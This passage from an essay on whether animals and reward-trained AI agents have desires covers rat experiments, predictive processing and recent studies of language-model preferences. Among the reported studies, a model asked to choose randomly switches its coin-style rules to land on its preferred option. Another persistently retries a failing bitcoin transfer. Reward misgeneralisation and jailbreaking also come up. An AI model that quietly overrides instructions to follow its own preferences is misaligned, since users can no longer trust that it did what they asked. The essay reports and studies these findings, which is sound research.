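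A learner that stored a value of −1 for the lever would have kept avoiding it until it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. The rats instead combined what they had learned about the lever with the current state of their bodies. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) credits this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a cue for food strongly motivates a hungry animal but not a full one, just as the food itself is more pleasant to a hungry animal. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) builds the idea into a model in which salt appetite changes the value of a learned cue from negative to positive.

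This seems to conflict with the experiments in which rats that had become less hungry pressed a lever as much as before until they had eaten the pellets in their new state. One difference is that those rats had learned to press for food, whereas the salt lever only signalled what was coming. That can't be the whole explanation because, according to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), rats that have never lacked sodium before will also work harder for salt as soon as they are short of it.

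Salt may be unusual. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) describes it as the only food known to act as a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. In that study, a salty taste reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal when the rats had enough sodium, but produced larger peaks than sugar did when they lacked it.

The lever result is good evidence for the Humean separation of belief and desire, because the rats' motivation reversed while what they had learned about the lever stayed the same. The rats that became ill after eating may have corrected their opinion of the food, but the rats in the lever experiment had no mistake to correct, since the solution really had been unpleasant when they tasted it. Still, someone who thinks that desires represent value can say that salt had become good for the rats and that their bodies registered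 this. The result fits Carruthers's account well. It counts against treating wanting as a stored record of past rewards, but not against treating it as a perception of present needs.

Schroeder has more difficulty with it. He holds that an animal's intrinsic desire is to keep its blood sugar, salt and so on at the right levels, and that its desires for particular foods are only instrumental. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants more than this for its own sake. An instrumental desire for salt also requires some belief that salt will help, and rats that had never lacked sodium had had no chance to learn this, so Schroeder would have to say that they knew it innately.

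The experiment doesn't show that the rats acted for a reason in Smith's sense. The lever was a signal, and gnawing it didn't get them any salt. They may have been drawn to it without having the goal of getting salt or any belief about how to get it.

### Making predictions come true

Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and tries to reduce the difference between its predictions and the signals that arrive. This difference is also called prediction error, but it concerns what the body senses, whereas the dopamine signal concerns reward. The brain can reduce sensory prediction error by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by acting to change the sensory signals.

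To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already raised. Because the arm is still down, the actual sensations don't match the prediction. This error activates reflexes that contract the muscles until they do. The process works only if the brain doesn't revise the prediction first, and whether it revises it depends on "precision", the weight it gives each source of information.

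Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C but the senses indicate 35°C. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the sensory signal, the revised estimate is (9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8°C. This is close to the original prediction, so most of the error remains until the person shivers or finds a coat. If the weights are reversed, the estimate falls to 35.2°C, which leaves little error for action to remove.

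The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that desires are just predictions of this sort. If so, one kind of state can have either direction of fit, depending on its precision, and action needs no separate state of desire. This looks like a clear alternative to the Humean theory.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

If the brain's only task is to avoid prediction error, it is hard to see why anyone goes out. A person could stay in a dark, silent room and accurately predict darkness and silence. Critics call this the dark-room problem. Humeans can easily answer that people go out because they want things that aren't in the room.

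Defenders of predictive processing reply that the brain makes some optimistic predictions that it doesn't revise when they turn out to be false. It predicts a full stomach, enough water and a normal temperature. As the person in the dark room gets hungry, the error grows, and she can reduce it only by going out to eat. Some defenders add that she also expects to satisfy her curiosity. This explains why she leaves, but it requires her brain to keep representing her situation as better than it is.

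In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum set out a further objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a woman drinks because her brain predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist ordinary evidence. Otherwise, two days without water would weaken it, and she would stop looking for water when she needed it most. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. Her brain could add an exception for contaminated water, but it would need countless others for everything else that might make drinking a bad idea. A Humean can say more simply that she now wants bottled drinks more than tap water, and that her other beliefs stay as they were.

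More recent models avoid the problem by adding preferred outcomes. An agent of this kind compares possible plans by their "expected free energy", which has two parts:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

A plan has lower expected ambiguity if it should provide useful information, and lower risk if it should lead to outcomes close to the ones the agent prefers. The agent tends to choose plans for which the sum of the two is low. If it prefers the taste of coffee, pouring a cup carries less risk than not pouring one. If it has no preferences about the outcomes, it chooses the plan that will reduce its uncertainty most.

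Junker and colleagues argue that this makes the theory Humean. The models store an agent's preferred outcomes separately from its beliefs about what it will observe and what its actions lead to. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue but still prefers red. We found the same separation in R-Max.

Some theorists insist that the preferences are still beliefs about what the agent will do and experience. But in these models "belief" is a technical term for a set of probabilities, so the word does not settle the direction of fit. How the preferences change matters more. In one proposal, the agent learns them as it learns everything else, by keeping count of what it observes. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor to an Italian village who picks dishes at random, happens to have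 spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti is what he likes. In simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal came to prefer the obstacles. Preferences that change in this way behave like beliefs, which makes them poor guides to action.

### Are stubborn predictions beliefs?

The version with stored preferences includes desires under another name. The version with only persistent predictions is less clear, but those predictions seem to be desires too. The prediction of a full stomach meets Smith's definition of a desire because it persists when the person senses that their stomach is empty, and it disposes them to eat. This definition is narrower than the trivial sense of "desire" that covers whatever moves someone, since a prediction that led to action but was revised on contrary evidence would not meet it.

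The prediction also lacks other roles that beliefs normally have. If the woman in the dark room believed that her stomach was full, she would conclude that she had no need to eat and stay where she was. But she decides what to do based on her information that she is hungry and that there is food outside, without using the prediction as a premise. So even here, explaining what she does requires one state that responds to how things are and another that persists until she changes them. The two states may be made of the same materials and differ only in precision, but Smith's argument allows that.

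Some followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston infer from his free energy principle that there are really no goals or desires. According to the principle, anything that maintains itself over time will appear to model and predict its surroundings. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may mean only that we can describe such things as if they made predictions. On that reading, it applies to oil drops and rocks as well as people, and it doesn't describe the mechanisms inside any of them, which may well include desires.

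Predictive processing therefore helps rationalists less than it seems to. The teacher's belief that she ought to mark the papers responds to evidence in the usual way, so it isn't a stubborn prediction. At most it could produce one, such as a prediction that she will finish marking tonight. Whether it could do so without any earlier preference for keeping her promises is the old question of where desires come from, and calling desires "predictions" doesn't answer it.

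## Do artificial agents trained by reward have desires?

The simulated rat stored one number for pressing the lever, and R-Max had separate tables for what to expect and what to value. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much harder to interpret. Developers train a model to predict text, then usually to give answers that earn a high reward. Both kinds of training adjust a vast set of numbers that nobody chose individually. To find out whether the trained model wants anything, we need to know what the training rewarded, what the model represents as a goal, and what it reliably brings about, all of which can differ.

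Suppose engineers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always in the top right corner. The program might learn to look for the exit or to head for the corner, and either would earn the same reward. If the engineers move the exit and the program still goes to the corner, it reliably does something other than what they rewarded. It may have a stored location that guides it there, or only habits about when to turn. A system can also reliably produce effects that are not its goals, such as the heat given off by any computer running the program.

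### Why reward need not be what the system wants

When the program reaches the exit, the training procedure changes the program's parameters to make it more likely to act the same way again. The program, like the simulated rat, needn't represent reward as something to get. The difference between being shaped by reward and wanting it is especially clear in language models, because developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed and give it no reward while people are using it.

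A system could still come to pursue reward. If it scored well on many different tasks, it may have learned to pursue either reward or something that always accompanied reward, and its behaviour in training may not show which. The answer depends on what that particular system has learned. Amir and colleagues point out that, in experiments generally, a subject's preferences may not match the reward that the experimenter designed.

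Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found preferences that reward doesn't obviously explain. They gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model do the one it chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required the same amount of writing, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

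Wang and colleagues suggest that the aims of training do not easily explain the models' aversion to tedious tasks, since developers often reward models for doing them. That is plausible, but they are inferring what developers rewarded. Training might also have favoured short answers to dull requests. Or the models may have learned the aversion from text by people who dislike tedious work, in which case it would come from training but not from reward.

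### Theories that count language agents as having desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most leading theories of belief and desire imply that some existing systems have both. They focus on language agents, programs that store observations and goals as text, give the relevant text to a language model, and carry out the actions it proposes. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions.

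On a dispositional theory such as Robert Stalnaker's, someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever would probably achieve it if her beliefs were true. The character seems to have this disposition towards the party. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Attributing the goal of a party to the character helps make sense of its many conversations, which would otherwise have little in common.

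Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider representationalism, on which beliefs and desires are internal representations that cause behaviour. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of this view, required that such states have content, have effects, and largely obey our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. The English sentences in the character's memory appear to meet these requirements. They also appear to count as beliefs and desires on David Lewis's version of functionalism, which identifies mental states by the roles that everyday psychology gives them. But psychofunctionalists take the roles from the science of the human mind, and a language agent may work too differently from us to fill them. Language agents may also lack desires on theories that define desire by felt pleasure.

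The Smallville character looks like a model Humean agent, because one could delete the sentence about the party and leave its observations unchanged, but its designers built in that separation. Engineers have long used designs with separate parts for beliefs, desires and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe how such a program updates its beliefs from its sensors, generates desires, and filters them into a consistent set of intentions. The labels alone are little evidence that the program has desires, because a file called "desires" would not contain any if nothing ever read it.

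In Smallville, the sentence about the party affects what the character does because a language model reads it and proposes the character's next action. The model might be working out how the character would act, as a novelist does. In an earlier paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs".

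The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain an answer to the comparison with fiction. Something lacks mental states of its own if the explanation of everything it does involves someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour. Puppets and fictional characters meet this condition, but no designer had beliefs about each thing the Smallville character would do. This answers the comparison when the designers are treated as the author. When the language model is treated as the author, the answer works only if we count the model as part of the agent, and the desire then belongs to the whole system, including the text.

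### Butlin's more cautious view

The same slides compare this argument with a 2024 paper by Patrick Butlin, who agrees that the Smallville characters are agents. According to the slides, he counts something as an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value explains what it produces, meaning that it uses information about its goals to get better at achieving them over several steps. He treats a chatbot trained only to predict text as a borderline case. Chatbots trained with reward qualify, although their training usually concerns single replies rather than whole conversations. The clearest case is Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve.

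Butlin doubts that representing a goal is enough for desire, citing Quinn's man with the radios. The man's state combines with his beliefs to make him turn radios on, but it is isolated from everything else he cares about. Butlin adds two conditions. A desire must play a part in practical reasoning, a process whose function is to find actions that serve the agent's objectives. The agent must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them cohere, for example by giving up a desire that keeps leading to frustration. The Smallville characters fail the coherence condition because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. Whether they meet the reasoning condition depends on whether the language model has learned to reason about means to ends while learning to predict text.

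Both sides are broadly functionalist, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on theories that require relatively little for a state to count as a desire, while Butlin requires it to play a much richer functional role. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what "desire" means. Smith's argument uses the word in the broad sense, in which the man does want the radios on, and a system could have a desire in this sense without meeting Butlin's requirements.

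The coherence condition also seems too strong for desire in the ordinary sense. Amy's craving for heroin conflicts with most of what she cares about, and a drug produced it, but we naturally say she wants heroin. The condition about reasoning matters more to a Humean. If the language model is only continuing a story about someone who wants a party, it is doubtful that the model itself has a goal that combines with a belief about means.

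Training matters more directly on the reward theory of desire. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that a common type of reward learner could have desires on this theory, because it treats things as rewards and produces a learning signal. So a language model is a better candidate for having desires during training than afterwards, when nothing it does changes its weights.

### Does an agent's goal persist?

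We can use Smith's definition to test whether a language-model agent has desires. If the agent desires to complete a task we give it, its goal should persist when it finds that the task is not done, and should dispose it to try whatever it believes would complete the task.

In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often each model tried before giving up. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 tried three times, waiting longer between attempts, then reported the failure and asked the user what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far more persistent. When the researchers let it choose the recipient, it was still trying in 68% of runs when they stopped it after 300 turns and about 149 attempts.

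So the goal persists for a while, but Smith's definition also requires the agent to adjust its means, which an automatic dialler doesn't do when it repeats a failed call. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, provides better evidence of such adjustment. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through simple grids, one square at a time, towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were the best available. Reflecting or rotating the grids made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it did not rely on a fixed route or a bias towards one direction.

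The agent did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. This doesn't show that it had lost the goal, because someone can want to get out of a maze and still be bad at finding the way.

### Does the goal belong to the model or to the instruction?

These agents can persist more easily than the woman who wants milk because the instruction usually stays in the text that the model reads before each step, so nothing in the model has to retain the goal. If we replaced "send the money" with "don't send the money", the agent would probably stop. The whole system, including the text, can meet Smith's definition even if the model alone has no desire to send money. A comment in the online discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a similar point about corporations, which can achieve long-term goals even though the components doing the work don't want to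 achieve them.

People take on goals from instructions too. Anscombe's shopper might be following a list his wife wrote, but something about him explains why he follows it, perhaps a wish to help her. The model itself may contribute a standing disposition to do what the text asks. Whether this disposition is a desire to follow instructions is much the same question as whether the teacher desires to do what she ought or is just disposed to act on her judgments.

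Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating language-model agents as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals. These agents inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them, and users can "jailbreak" them, or get them to abandon their rules by wording a request cleverly. This is a good reason not to infer a stable desire from one successful task, but it doesn't show that the models contribute nothing of their own.

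Betley and colleagues found signs that artificial agents trained by reward have desires. In the bitcoin experiment, the models tried harder for some recipients than for others, although the instruction was otherwise the same. The more a model said it would like a donation to a recipient, the more attempts it tended to make, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were at most seventeen recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance.

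Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to choose randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 chose the activities it had rated highly much more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when it could consult a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and to 0.14 when it had a tool that flipped a coin.

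Models could have used the clock to choose at random, but they often looked at the time before deciding what it meant. In one pair of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was choosing between climbing a mountain, which it had rated 73, and a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In the first run, it decided that an even number meant the mountain. In the second, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule that selected the mountain again.

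This looks very like a goal in Smith's sense, because different means led to the same outcome. It can't have come from the instruction, which it went against. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have been choosing what they thought best for the friends, since their ratings for that were very similar. Even then, they would have had a goal that nobody gave them. The goal was not very robust, since little of the bias remained with the coin.

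### Do models work harder for what they say they prefer?

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when the question was repeated. In separate sessions, the researchers offered the models pairs of tasks, and a model was more likely to choose the task it had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did the tasks, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41.

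These results show that the models' reports agree with their choices. The results are weaker evidence that motivation improves the work, because a model may give higher ratings to tasks it can do well. For example, counting to a billion got a low rating, and no model could have done it properly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what would happen if the model did it well. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the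 bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models judged the writing without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

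The prospect of an outcome the models had ranked highly made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. They could have written better, since they did when told to make an effort.

This is close to a test of the Humean theory. If someone wants pandas saved and believes that a better essay would save them, she has a desire and a means-end belief, so we would expect her to try harder. The test also resembles outcome devaluation experiments, in which rats that had learned to dislike a food pressed a lever less for it. The models, however, wrote just as well for outcomes they ranked low. They had also been told to write a good piece, which gave them a reason to do so whatever the outcome, so the comparison isn't exact.

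A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This weakens the objection, but the harmful outcomes may have triggered something like a partial refusal, which wouldn't require the models to believe the sponsor was real.

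The post also distinguishes the study from that of Nahum and colleagues, because a report of liking a task may itself be a prediction of doing it well. The results of Betley and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the study, since their models did try harder for recipients they liked. One difference is that sending money directly produces the preferred outcome, whereas an essay does so only by winning a prize. Perhaps the models' preferences affect choices between actions and outcomes in front of them, but combine poorly with beliefs about more distant means. If so, these preferences are more like the stored values of a model-free learner than like Smith's desires.

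Wang and colleagues also found that models strongly prefer some kinds of question to others. A typical model would choose its favourite kind over its least favourite about 97% of the time. The favourites were usually questions the researchers had constructed from what models wrote when free to write anything. This finding may therefore partly reflect that models tend to write the same sort of thing whether they are choosing a question or a subject.

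Experiments that attach costs to choices might distinguish preferences from such habits. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' reported preferences with their behaviour when reading letters in a simulated environment, where some choices earned more coins. The models did not always take the most profitable option, which suggests that coins were not all that mattered to them. But the costs and rewards affected several kinds of behaviour at once, and the researchers recommend that future experiments tie them to only one.

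### Can we find the goal inside the model?

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to recover information from their model's internal activity as it moved through a grid. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal square, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. Its activity contained more about the layout and longer plans before it reasoned in writing about what to do, and more about the next move afterwards.

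The map is good evidence of something like belief, but the position of the goal square is also just a fact about the grid, and a model that had to avoid that square would need the same map. To find something like a desire, researchers would have to identify what differs between a model that heads for the square and one that keeps away from it. The plans are better evidence of something like desire, although either model could plan to move left and then up.

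The model also sometimes moved towards keys it had no use for, although it had been told to reach a different goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. It may have learned from its training text that keys usually matter, or inferred this from the prompt, which explained what the key was.

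In standard reinforcement learning, the designer first specifies the possible states and then assigns rewards to them. Amir and colleagues argue instead that an agent's description and evaluation of the world arise together from its goals. If so, we might not find a map of the world separate from the agent's goals. Amir and colleagues draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants a drink, for example, counts various objects as cups because any of them would do.

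In their theory, a goal is an order of preference among patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Patterns that the agent ranks equally belong to the same "telic state". A hungry rat can treat two ways of running a maze as one if they are equally likely to lead to food. When it is thirsty, it will group them by how likely they are to lead to water instead.

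Some of what Arghal and colleagues found fits this picture, since the model's internal activity changed as it worked out what to do. But the theory doesn't remove the distinction between belief and desire. A rat that wants to avoid the food, perhaps because it has made the rat ill, needs to group its routes exactly as the hungry rat does, by how likely they are to lead to food, but it prefers them in the reverse order. Two agents can therefore share a set of telic states and want opposite things. The theory also assumes, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what it will observe. That model serves as the agent's beliefs, and it stays the same when the rat goes from hungry to thirsty.
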